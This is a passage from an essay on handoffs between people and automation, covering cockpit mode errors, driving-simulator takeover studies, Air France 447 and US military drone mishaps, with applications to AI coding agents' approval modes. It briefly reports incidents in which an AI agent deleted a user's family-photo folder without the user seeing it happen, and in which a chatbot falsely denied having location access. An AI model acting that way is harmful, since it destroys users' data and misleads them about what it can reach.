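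Experienced pilots sometimes stayed at the highest level of automation because, they said, switching back and forth made the active modes and targets harder to track. When the researchers asked for an unplanned descent at 29,000 feet, 79 percent of the experienced pilots reprogrammed the vertical navigation mode, while 83 percent of the trainees switched to a simpler one. The experienced pilots also felt they had enough time to reprogram the computer. For a climb to 5,000 feet soon after takeoff, 79 percent of them chose the simpler mode, which let them spend less time looking down at a keyboard.

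This supports a narrower version of the premise. People have trouble when they share a task with a machine under rules that keep changing, particularly if the machine changes them itself. A fixed division of work could restrict the machine just as much and be easier to follow.

### Modes in an AI agent

The definition of a mode also applies to coding agents. Given the same request to delete old files, an agent might propose a list of files in a planning mode, ask for permission in Claude Code's Manual mode, or delete them immediately in auto mode if the classifier allows it. An agent waiting for permission is in yet another mode if pressing Enter approves a command instead of sending a message.

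Step approval doesn't have to add many modes. The user has only one rule to remember if the agent asks before every action, or if it never asks. Exceptions make the rules harder to follow. If a user can give standing permission to any of ten commands, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of permissions. The user doesn't have to memorize them all, but does need to know whether the next command will run without a prompt.

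Claude Code also makes indirect mode changes. When repeated blocks pause auto mode, a programmer who has left the agent to work may come back hours later to find it waiting for an answer. Losing a restriction could be more dangerous. If an instruction not to upload changes drops out of a long conversation, the user may keep relying on a limit that no longer exists.

Approval prompts could also make an agent easier to follow. Sarter and Woods considered a similar idea for cockpits, called "management by consent", in which every member of the team, human or machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. They thought this could help people keep track of past commands and predict what the automation would do. But they thought making everyone check everything would be counterproductive, since automation is supposed to reduce people's work.

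Some users of AI agents have misjudged what an agent was doing or could access. Wang and colleagues connect such failures to earlier research on mode error and automation surprise. They found limited visibility in 38 of their 695 incidents, meaning that users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. One user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a computer desktop, and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Meta's AI app published personal conversations in a public feed without users being fully aware of it.

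Users can also be wrong about an agent's permissions because the agent misinforms them. In another incident, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

These incidents are weak evidence about whether restricting an agent makes mode confusion more common. Half of the 38 cases involved low autonomy, compared with 65 percent of all incidents, so limited visibility was more common among the high-autonomy incidents. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because public reports aren't a representative sample. Their low-autonomy group also includes chatbots and voice assistants, which are very different from a coding agent that asks for approval.

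A better test would give people the same agent with different numbers of modes, and announce the mode changes to only some of them. Interrupting people to ask what mode the agent is in could spoil the result, because Sarter and Woods warn that such questions can draw attention to things people had overlooked. They prefer to add events to the task that should make an alert person act differently. For a coding agent, the experimenter could switch off the approval prompts midway through a job and see whether the user still gives it a command that is safe only when the prompts are on.

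## How well people take over from automation

The second premise of the argument against frequent handoffs is that people often take over badly or make bad decisions when a machine returns control to them. This can happen even when they know which mode the machine is in. For example, they may have been reading when the alarm sounded, or may not know why the machine returned control. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in driving simulators, by returning control of a car to thousands of drivers and recording what they did.

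### The steps of a takeover

Taking over requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People maintain it with little effort while driving a car, because steering and checking the mirrors keep them informed. Once the car has been driving itself for a while, they may be "out of the loop", meaning they no longer follow the situation closely enough to act right away.

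*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into stages, from perceiving a signal to steering or braking. The driver then has to bring the car back under steady control, which makes roughly six steps, each requiring different information.

| Step | What the driver does | What the driver needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Registers an alarm or a change in how the car moves | That they must take over, and how soon |
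| Look | Turns from a phone to the road and mirrors | Where the problem is |
| Understand | Works out what is going on | Why the automation is stopping and what nearby traffic is doing |
| Decide | Chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on | Which options are safe, such as an empty lane |
| Act | Uses the wheel and pedals | Which functions the car still performs |
| Stabilize | Corrects the car's speed and position | How the car is responding and whether the danger has passed |

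A loud alarm is usually enough to get a driver to start taking over. In the few experiments that compared kinds of warning, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to one they could hear or feel than to one they could only see. But a driver can't learn from a beep that there is a motorcycle in the blind spot.

Drivers may also have to guess why the car is behaving as it is. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 US owners of partly automated cars, most of them Teslas. One had seen his car swerve around a deer but thought it would drive straight through a large box. Another believed the car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. The drivers relied on such theories to decide where to use the automation but had little information to check them against. A driver whose theory is wrong may not be ready to take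 over where it is necessary.

### Urgent takeovers

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested whether five or seven seconds of warning is enough for a distracted driver to take control. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees rode in a car that drove itself at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and an alarm told them to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and the others had seven. A comparison group drove the same route themselves and got no alarm.

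With five seconds of warning, the drivers who took over reacted quickly, first braking after 2.1 seconds on average and first steering after 2.3 seconds. But they drove much more roughly than the comparison group, as measured by their accelerations.

| Drivers | Time before the crash site | Mean acceleration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took over from automation | 5 seconds | 6.81 m/s² | 3.29 |
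| Drove throughout | 5 seconds | 2.89 m/s² | 1.52 |
| Took over from automation | 7 seconds | 5.67 m/s² | 3.94 |
| Drove throughout | 7 seconds | 1.78 m/s² | 0.46 |

The standard deviation measures how far individual drivers typically were from the mean. In the seven-second condition, it was more than eight times as large for drivers taking over as for those who had been driving all along. Most of those already driving steered gently around the crash. Some of those taking over did the same, but others braked or swerved almost as hard as the tires' grip allowed, so another motorist would have had trouble predicting what the car would do.

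Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Three of them stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes didn't look over their shoulder first. The researchers had left the next lane empty and thought the risk of a collision would otherwise have been high.

The analysis included only 28 drivers who took over and 13 who drove throughout, just five of whom were in the five-second condition. Telling people that the system was flawless also made this close to a worst case. Because the comparison group was already driving, the results show only that a handoff is worse than continuous manual driving. The comparison that matters for fuller autonomy is with a car that continues on its own, which the experiment didn't test. This car had reached a limit of its automation, so the alternative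 to an imperfect human takeover might have been a crash.

### The spread of takeover times

Many takeovers are less urgent, such as when a car is about to leave the highway. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people rode in a simulated car while either monitoring it or reading a newspaper. The car prompted them to take over in normal traffic, with no hazard ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers who had been reading were slower on average, and their times varied more.

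Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020) explain in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could be far slower than their group's average, and that collisions happen to the outliers.

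Groups that took longer on average to take over also had more varied takeover times. Across the 397 results that reported both figures, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. Urgency reduced both. The group averages had a mean of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with low urgency, where they also varied almost three times as much. A short deadline therefore makes it easier to predict when people will act, but in the BMW experiment it also led to worse driving.

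The spread of response times matters as well as the average. Suppose two groups of drivers both take three seconds on average to respond and have seven seconds to do so. The standard deviation is half a second in one group and two seconds in the other. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times in which a few people are much slower than the rest, practically nobody in the first group misses the deadline, while about 4.5 percent of drivers in the second group do.

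A designer could give everyone more time, but this has costs too. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommended anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice, though several studies suggest that it is too short for many drivers. If the warning comes much too early, however, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a safety margin:

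warning time = predicted takeover time + margin

In the studies compared in one review, the recommended warning left an average margin of 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. To set the warning this way, the car would have to predict its driver's takeover time, and the review identifies 23 factors that affect it, including fatigue and trust in the automation. Takeovers in real cars can differ a lot from those in simulators, where researchers did most of this work.

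Some cars on the road have given far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. The cars signaled the driver to take over about half a second before they left the lane. Hardly anyone could respond that quickly, so the driver would have to notice the problem without the signal.

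### Regular handoffs and stable control

A driver who has touched the brake hasn't finished taking over from the automation. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how long drivers needed to regain steady control, and whether knowing when the handoff was coming helped. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, people rode along a highway at about 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation came back on.

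Drivers took about 10 seconds to actually resume control. They then made a burst of steering corrections, and their steering stabilized 35 to 40 seconds after the handoff. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometer in that time. A warning that relies on the car's sensors detecting an obstacle ahead could not come that early.

Other measures of a successful takeover give shorter times. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* cites earlier research in which drivers steadied the car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but benefited from more time when they had to decide something, such as whether to change lanes. The length of a takeover therefore depends on whether the researcher times the first press of the brake, a steady path or a sound decision.

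Drivers watched the road more steadily and steered with better control when handoffs were regular and they could expect them. After unexpected handoffs, drivers' gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. The lowest speed after the first handoff also varied more when the handoff was unexpected, with a standard deviation of 6.4 meters per second, compared with 1.8 when it was expected.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predictability, because the irregular handoffs happened only when drivers were already looking away. Those drivers might have done badly even with advance notice. Still, the results suggest that drivers can manage a handoff every six minutes if it follows a simple rule. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers responded about half a second sooner when they could anticipate a takeover request, and were one second faster at their second takeover than at their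 first.

Some drivers never complete all the steps of taking over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which some people braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who concluded that in some situations the car should stop itself without asking the driver for help. In a similar 2026 design, described in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, the car adds up the time its driver needs to react, take the controls and stabilize the vehicle. If it would reach the hazard sooner than that, the car intensifies its warning and starts braking or steering to safety by itself.

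### Air France Flight 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how a takeover can fail even when the person responds immediately. On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode that lacked their usual protection against stalling, which is when the wings lose much of their lift.

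According to the final report by France's air accident investigator, the BEA (2012), the captain was on a rest break, and one of the two copilots said almost at once that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and the plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

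The crew noticed the handoff and acted within seconds, but they didn't understand the situation. The cockpit displayed no explicit message that the speed readings disagreed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It later stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out what was happening from these confusing signs.

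The BEA also found that the copilots had received no training in flying the plane by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. The autopilot normally flew the plane at that height, so they would have had little practice either.

The accident shows that a sudden handoff can put a person in control at the hardest moment, with worse information than the autopilot had a minute earlier and little recent practice. One accident can't show how often such takeovers fail, and other Airbus crews had kept control of the plane after losing their speed readings in cruise. The existing autopilot couldn't have continued, because it depended on the speed data that had failed.

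### What happened to Level 3 cars

Level 3 cars let drivers stop watching the road but are designed to rely on them to take over. Several carmakers have retreated from Level 3, as one might expect if people are so bad at taking over.

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to offer a Level 3 system in the United States. It launched Drive Pilot in late 2023 and temporarily withdrew it in January 2026 (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). According to WardsAuto, the system worked only in California and Nevada at up to 40 mph. BMW has also left its Level 3 system out of the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, though it is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Stellantis shelved its own program in 2025.

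These decisions are weak evidence about how well people take over, because the companies had other reasons for them. S&P Global (2026) attributes the retreat to high costs, slow regulation and the small number of places where the systems worked. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving. Frequent handoffs may have contributed indirectly, since S&P Global says the systems regularly deactivated, which disappointed customers who had paid €6,000 to €7,000 for them.

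Not all of the replacements give the machine more autonomy. Mercedes and BMW are now selling advanced Level 2 systems, which still need constant supervision. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took over faster at Level 2 than at Level 3 and above, averaging 2.14 seconds compared with 2.80, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Mercedes is also testing a driverless Level 4 taxi in Abu Dhabi and developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph.

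Other companies are still moving toward Level 3. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and a pilot fleet of one of them had driven more than 150,000 kilometers by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December that BYD had deployed several test vehicles to begin preparing for highway speeds. General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

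### More automation and worse recovery

Takeover experiments mostly look at a single handoff. Other studies look at how people's ability to recover changes with the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, analyzing, deciding and acting the machine does.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the basic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on work in industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and step in when it does. Bainbridge pointed out that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening.

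People have trouble taking over from automation for two reasons. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a process may have become a novice at controlling it by hand. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing. In manually run plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to prepare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

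Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants chose driving routes either on their own or with one of several levels of automation from an expert system, a program that uses rules to recommend decisions. At one level, the program recommended a choice and acted only if the person consented. At another, it went ahead unless the person objected, and at the highest level it made all the decisions.

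When the program failed, people who had relied on full automation had more trouble resuming the task and took longer to decide than those who had kept some control. They had still perceived the basic facts about the routes, but they understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This is evidence for partial autonomy, at least for recovery, because asking for people's consent kept them more involved.

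*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, covered 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce people's workload, but it also reduced their situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this tradeoff the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

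The harm was most likely once automation went from analyzing information to selecting actions. A program that highlights a suspicious reading leaves the decision to its user, while one that recommends closing a valve has already made most of it. An AI agent that proposes a command has selected an action, even if it then waits for approval. Requiring approval for each step might therefore preserve less of people's understanding than it appears to, even if they don't tire of approving commands.

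Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the trade-off holds outside simple laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they studied trained nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and didn't find the predicted pattern. These operators work in crews, follow written procedures and practice for failures, any of which might help them when automation stops working. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

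A null result from a small group of professionals can't rule out a moderate effect, but it makes it risky to apply findings from briefly trained volunteers to experts at work. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, described another mixed result in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). In a limited experiment with an Army drone, supervising a computer helped people under normal conditions. It could slow them down in a simulated accident, but they did no worse than people using manual control.

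### Rare handoffs and frequent ones

The evidence supports a qualified version of the second premise. People often take over slowly or roughly when they haven't been actively involved, and their responses vary widely. But most of this evidence concerns sudden handoffs after the machine has been working alone, so it counts against rare handoffs at least as much as against frequent ones.

If a system hands over control n times and each handoff has a chance q of going wrong, the expected number of bad handoffs is:

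n × q

Fuller autonomy reduces the number of handoffs to people, but it may make each one more likely to go wrong, because people get less practice at taking over and know less about what the machine has been doing. Suppose a partially autonomous system makes 100 handoffs a year and 1 percent of them go wrong, which is one bad handoff a year. A more autonomous version makes only 10. If 5 percent of those go wrong, it has one bad handoff every two years. At 10 percent it has one a year, the same as the first system, and at 20 percent it has two.

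There would be fewer handoffs to forecast, but an overseer who gets an urgent call would also have less idea how the handoff will turn out. At a 1 percent failure rate, the best forecast for a single handoff has an average squared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.09 at 10 percent.

These percentages are invented. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster the second time, which suggests that q can fall with practice, but a faster response isn't necessarily a better one. To settle this, researchers would have to give people the same machine and the same total amount of work, vary only the number of handoffs, and measure the failures between handoffs as well as during them.

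The results therefore give a reason to choose a machine that can reach a safe state without urgent help, but not to prefer fuller autonomy with a human backup over partial autonomy. A Level 4 car that can pull over by itself doesn't need its passenger to be awake, although a remote helper may still have to get it moving again.

An AI agent can often reach a safe state more easily than a car, because it can simply stop. If a coding agent gets stuck after three hours, the programmer may be as unaware of what has been happening as a driver reading a newspaper, but the files don't change while the programmer reads the log. The programmer has less time if the agent gets stuck halfway through moving a live database, because customers can't place orders until somebody works out which records it has moved.

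## What mishap records of uncrewed aircraft and boats show

The third premise of the argument against frequent handoffs is that real failures cluster at handoffs. Military uncrewed aircraft are a good test of this because people on the ground routinely hand over control of many of them mid-flight, and the US armed services have kept records of their accidents since the 1980s.

### How the military counts mishaps

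The armed services call accidents mishaps and classify them by severity. A Class A mishap, the most serious kind, kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or costs more than a set threshold, which has risen over the years. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) lists the Army's thresholds at the time, and *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) gives the Air Force's more recent ones.

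| Class | Army, 2004 | Air Force, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million or more | $2 million or more |
| B | $200,000 to $1 million | $500,000 to $2 million |
| C | $20,000 to $200,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| D | $2,000 to $20,000 | $20,000 to $50,000 |

A mishap's class depends on the aircraft's price as well as on what went wrong. A rough landing that causes damage equal to a tenth of the aircraft's value costs $2 million on a Global Hawk, a large Air Force reconnaissance plane, but $32,500 on the Army's small Shadow. By 2004 standards, the Global Hawk's landing would be a Class A mishap and the Shadow's would be Class C.

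To compare fleets that fly different amounts, safety offices calculate a rate:

mishaps per 100,000 flight hours = 100,000 × mishaps ÷ flight hours

A fleet with four mishaps in 50,000 hours has a rate of 8 per 100,000 hours, while a fleet with ten mishaps in 500,000 hours has a rate of only 2, despite having more mishaps.

### Five aircraft and their pilots

Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorted the accidents of five military aircraft by cause. Williams counted an accident under human factors if the crew made a mistake that contributed to it, or if a poor display or alarm left them without information they needed. Maintenance errors had their own category, and an accident could fall under more than one category.

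| Aircraft | How it takes off and lands | Accidents | Human factors involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | A pilot beside the runway flies it by sight | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Shadow | A launcher and an automatic landing system | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| Pioneer | A pilot lands it by sight; ships usually launch it mechanically | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Predator | A pilot in a control station uses its forward camera | 12 | 8 (67%) |
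| Global Hawk | It follows a program | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Two pilots take turns flying a Hunter. An external pilot stands beside the runway and handles the takeoff with a controller like a hobbyist's. After the climb, an internal pilot in a ground control station takes over and sets the plane's altitude, heading and speed with knobs, and an autopilot handles the rest of the flying. The external pilot takes the plane back for landing, so a normal flight includes two handoffs.

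Ten of the 15 human-factors accidents involved mistakes by the external pilot, seven on landing and three on takeoff. One reason is that left and right reverse when the plane is flying toward the pilot, so moving the stick left turns it to the pilot's right. This would be a problem even if one person flew the whole mission, so most of these accidents are better evidence against flying by hand than against handoffs.

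The Shadow has no external pilot, and human factors contributed to a much smaller share of its accidents. But its automatic landing system failed in six of the 24 accidents. Together, human factors and landing-system failures account for at most 11 accidents, or 46 percent, almost the same as the Hunter's share for human factors alone. The Army may have exchanged one kind of accident for another. Landing the Shadow also still requires people. The crew in the control station can't see it touch down, so an observer outside tells them when to stop the engine.

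The Pioneer, which the Navy and Marine Corps flew, also needed an external pilot. Landing errors contributed to 19 percent of its accidents, close to the Hunter's 22 percent. But human factors overall contributed to a far smaller share of accidents for the Pioneer than for the Hunter, partly because the Pioneer's equipment failed so often. Mechanical or electrical problems contributed to 65 percent of Pioneer accidents and 50 percent of Hunter accidents. Williams attributes the poor reliability of uncrewed aircraft largely to cost-cutting, such as using wooden propellers and giving less attention to waterproofing.

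Predator pilots flew with a joystick from a control station and saw only what a camera with a 30-degree field of view showed them. Procedural errors contributed to six of the eight human-factors accidents, and the controls made some errors easy. One pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. A key sequence that operated the lights was almost the same as one that cut the engine. The main display didn't show whether the autopilot was on, and pilots had to go through four menus to turn it off, which took about seven seconds.

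### Accidents during handoffs

In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Williams (2006) looked more closely at accidents involving a transfer of control and found that almost every uncrewed system then in use had had such accidents.

Before one Hunter flight, a maintenance worker switched off the autopilot and forgot to switch it back on. This made no difference during takeoff, which the external pilot flew without the autopilot. The internal pilot then took over, expecting the autopilot to be working, and no display showed that it was off. The plane descended without the pilot noticing, and crashed. In another Hunter accident, during a training handover between two external pilots, the pilot taking over skipped some checks and missed a switch in the wrong position.

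An Army crew damaged two Shadow aircraft on a single mission. After the automatic landing system failed on one, the crew sent it a command to stop its engine, but its broken antenna couldn't receive the command, so the control station stored it. When the crew took control of another Shadow that was coming in to land, the station sent it the stored command, and its engine stopped. The crew hadn't completed the handoff checklist, and their screen didn't clearly show that a command was still pending.

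In July 2004, a console failed during a test flight of an Altair, a close relative of the larger Predator B. The crew switched control to the console beside it, where a fuel switch was apparently in the wrong position, and the engine stopped. The plane was high enough for the pilot to restart the engine. In another case, a Predator crew carried out the steps of a handoff in the wrong order and turned off both the engine and the system that kept the aircraft stable. It dived into the ground.

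In most of these cases, the people taking over didn't know how the aircraft or their own controls were set. This resembles mode confusion in a cockpit, except that there is also a second console, whose settings can differ from those in use. Williams suggested linking the two stations so that the receiving station's settings must match the other's before it takes control. This would make each handoff safer but wouldn't reduce the number of handoffs.

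A checklist alone doesn't solve the problem. In June 2016, a crew took over an Air Force MQ-9 Reaper at 8,500 feet over Nevada, without realizing that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000. According to Jaussi and Hoffmann, the crew engaged the minimum altitude while working through the handover checklist, and the plane began to climb. The pilot thought something had malfunctioned and used a command that gave manual control quickly but also disabled the autopilot and automatic stall protection. The pilot then returned to the checklist while the plane slowed. About two minutes after the handoff, it stalled and spiraled to the ground.

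### The Predator B crash near Nogales

An accident in Arizona shows in more detail how a handoff can make an aircraft unpredictable to everyone involved. US Customs and Border Protection owned the plane, a Predator B, the same type as the Reaper. The manufacturer's pilots flew it from a control station with two nearly identical consoles. Normally, a pilot flew the plane from one while a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other.

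Each console had a lever whose function depended on who was using it. For the pilot, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve, which stopped the engine. For the camera operator, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. Anyone switching flight control to the camera operator's console therefore had to push its lever forward first, or the engine would stop.

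According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot's console froze at about 3:30 a.m. on April 25, 2006. In a hurry, the pilot switched to the camera console without using the checklist, which included a step to match the two consoles' levers. Four seconds later, a display warned that the engine had stopped. The station used the same warning sound for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought it concerned the satellite link. The pilot saw that the plane was losing altitude but didn't know why.

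The pilot and technician then deliberately cut the radio link. This should have made the plane climb by itself and fly a programmed route until they could reconnect, but it couldn't climb without an engine. To save its battery, it also shut down its satellite link and the transponder that identified it to air traffic controllers. It sank below radio range and crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

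The Federal Aviation Administration had required an automatic recovery procedure so that the plane would behave predictably if it lost contact. Controllers expected it to follow the same course as on earlier occasions, at 15,000 feet. Instead, they had to keep other aircraft out of the airspace from 15,000 feet down to the ground. The pilot didn't know where the plane was when they asked him.

The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilot in the Nogales crash for not using the checklist, and also cited the absence of an instructor who was supposed to be in the control station. But the pilot had only 27 hours of experience on the Predator B. He had 519 on the Predator A, which had no lever that needed to be matched between consoles, and his records listed no specific training in switching consoles. A log showed 16 console lockups in less than five months. The board's *Safety Recommendation*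 (2007) adds that the Altair's engine had stopped in a similar way less than two years earlier. After the Nogales crash, there was a proposal to block any transfer between consoles while their levers were in different positions.

Johnson and Shea (2008), in *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, trace the accident further back, to a habit of working around faults and to an agency that both ran the flights and regulated them. They argue that as operators rely more on autonomous aircraft, interactions between people and systems become more important causes of major accidents. They also criticize studies that count operator errors without examining their causes.

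The console had frozen before the handoff, so the pilot couldn't have carried on as he was. But if he had cut the radio link first, with the engine still running, the plane would probably have flown its programmed route while the crew tried to reconnect from a mobile control station that was already operating. More autonomy would then have been safer than a handoff, at least for a while. The programmed route didn't include a landing, so the plane would eventually have run out of fuel if nobody had restored the link.

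### Accidents caused by automation

The Global Hawk needs far less human control in flight because it follows a prepared plan from takeoff to landing, while the crew mostly monitors it and operates its sensors. After one Global Hawk landed at an alternate airport because of a temperature problem, its crew told it to start taxiing. They didn't know that the plan set a taxi speed of 155 knots. The plane accelerated until it was going too fast to make a turn. It ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

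Williams explains that the planning software set a speed of 155 knots between any two points on the route whose altitudes differed by more than a certain amount. The rule was meant to control the plane's descent, and the programmers hadn't expected two points on the ground to differ that much in altitude.

People had plenty of time to find this error. Planning could begin 270 days before a flight, and writing and checking the plan took three to five weeks. The crew's job was simpler because they had fewer decisions to make during the flight, but they still had to approve a movement without knowing its speed. The status reports were also hard to read because they were in hexadecimal, a number system that programmers use.

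In November 2000, a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, crashed after workers damaged its antennas while it was on the ground. The damage made the altimeter read 2 feet when the helicopter was hovering at 500 feet. When the helicopter received the command to land, it descended 2 feet, registered that it had landed and shut down its engine. The software worked as designed, but its designers hadn't foreseen that false reading.

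Some accidents involve both a handoff and a weakness in the automation. In June 2003, NASA's Helios, a lightweight aircraft for long flights at high altitude, broke apart in turbulence. About ten minutes earlier, its pilot was struggling with several demands, including preparations for a handoff. The control panel offered only autopilot-style commands, so the pilot had no way to steady the aircraft directly. Someone counting accidents could reasonably assign this one to either cause.

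An uncrewed aircraft can also switch back to automatic control at a bad time. U.S. Air Force investigators describe how a $21.5 million Reaper was lost in August 2023. The plane had just touched down and the pilot had moved the throttle to idle when the control station lost its link to the aircraft. The Reaper automatically set its engine to full power to take off again, while the pilot's throttle lever stayed at idle.

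Drone boats have had similar problems. In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents during US Navy tests. In one, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were dealing with a software fault, another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. They are a reason for caution about prototypes, but two test accidents can't show how often such boats fail or whether fewer handoffs would help.

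### Why shares can mislead

Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) found human factors in 133 of 221 US military mishaps over ten years, or 60.2 percent. The share varies greatly from study to study, even for closely related aircraft, so this figure does not settle whether people are the main problem. Jaussi and Hoffmann summarize several studies of the Predator and Reaper, including Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) and Giese, Carr and Chahl (2013).

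| Study | What it counted | Share involving people |
|---|---|---|
| Williams (2004) | Class A Predator mishaps, 1999–2003 | 67% |
| Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) | Air Force mishaps, mostly Predators, 1993–2003 | 79.1% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) | 54 Predator mishaps and 41 near misses, 1997–2005 | 50.5% |
| Giese and colleagues (2013) | 52 Class A Predator and Reaper mishaps, 2004–2012 | 42% |

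The studies cover different years and kinds of events, and their definitions of human involvement vary. For example, Tvaryanas and Thompson counted failures by crew members, while Williams also counted poor displays. Johnson and Shea note that analysts have assigned different causes to the same accidents.

The share of mishaps attributed to human error can also rise without people making more mistakes. Suppose an aircraft has ten mishaps from equipment failure and five from human error per 100,000 hours, so human error accounts for 33 percent. If better engines reduce the equipment failures to two, human error accounts for 71 percent, although the total rate has dropped from 15 to 7. Similarly, the Shadow's low share of human-factors mishaps could mean that its crews made fewer mistakes per hour, or that its equipment failed more often.

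Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that equipment problems were the main cause of Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006, but that human error later accounted for 83 percent. Better equipment can't fully explain this shift, because the magazine also reported that the mishap rate was rising.

Rates are more informative, but they depend on how long an aircraft has been in service. The Reaper had 11.5 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over its first 100,000 hours, and 3.5 over its first 1.14 million. The second figure includes the early accidents, so the rate after the first 100,000 hours was about 2.7. The cumulative rates of crewed fighters fell similarly between the same two points, from 10.6 to 3.9 for the F-15 and from 15.2 to 6.8 for the F-16.

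Comparing a new uncrewed aircraft with an old crewed one would therefore be unfair. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 A-10 attack planes. But by then the Predator fleet had flown about 141,000 hours, and the A-10 fleet about 4.4 million. The two aircraft also differ in price, design and mission.

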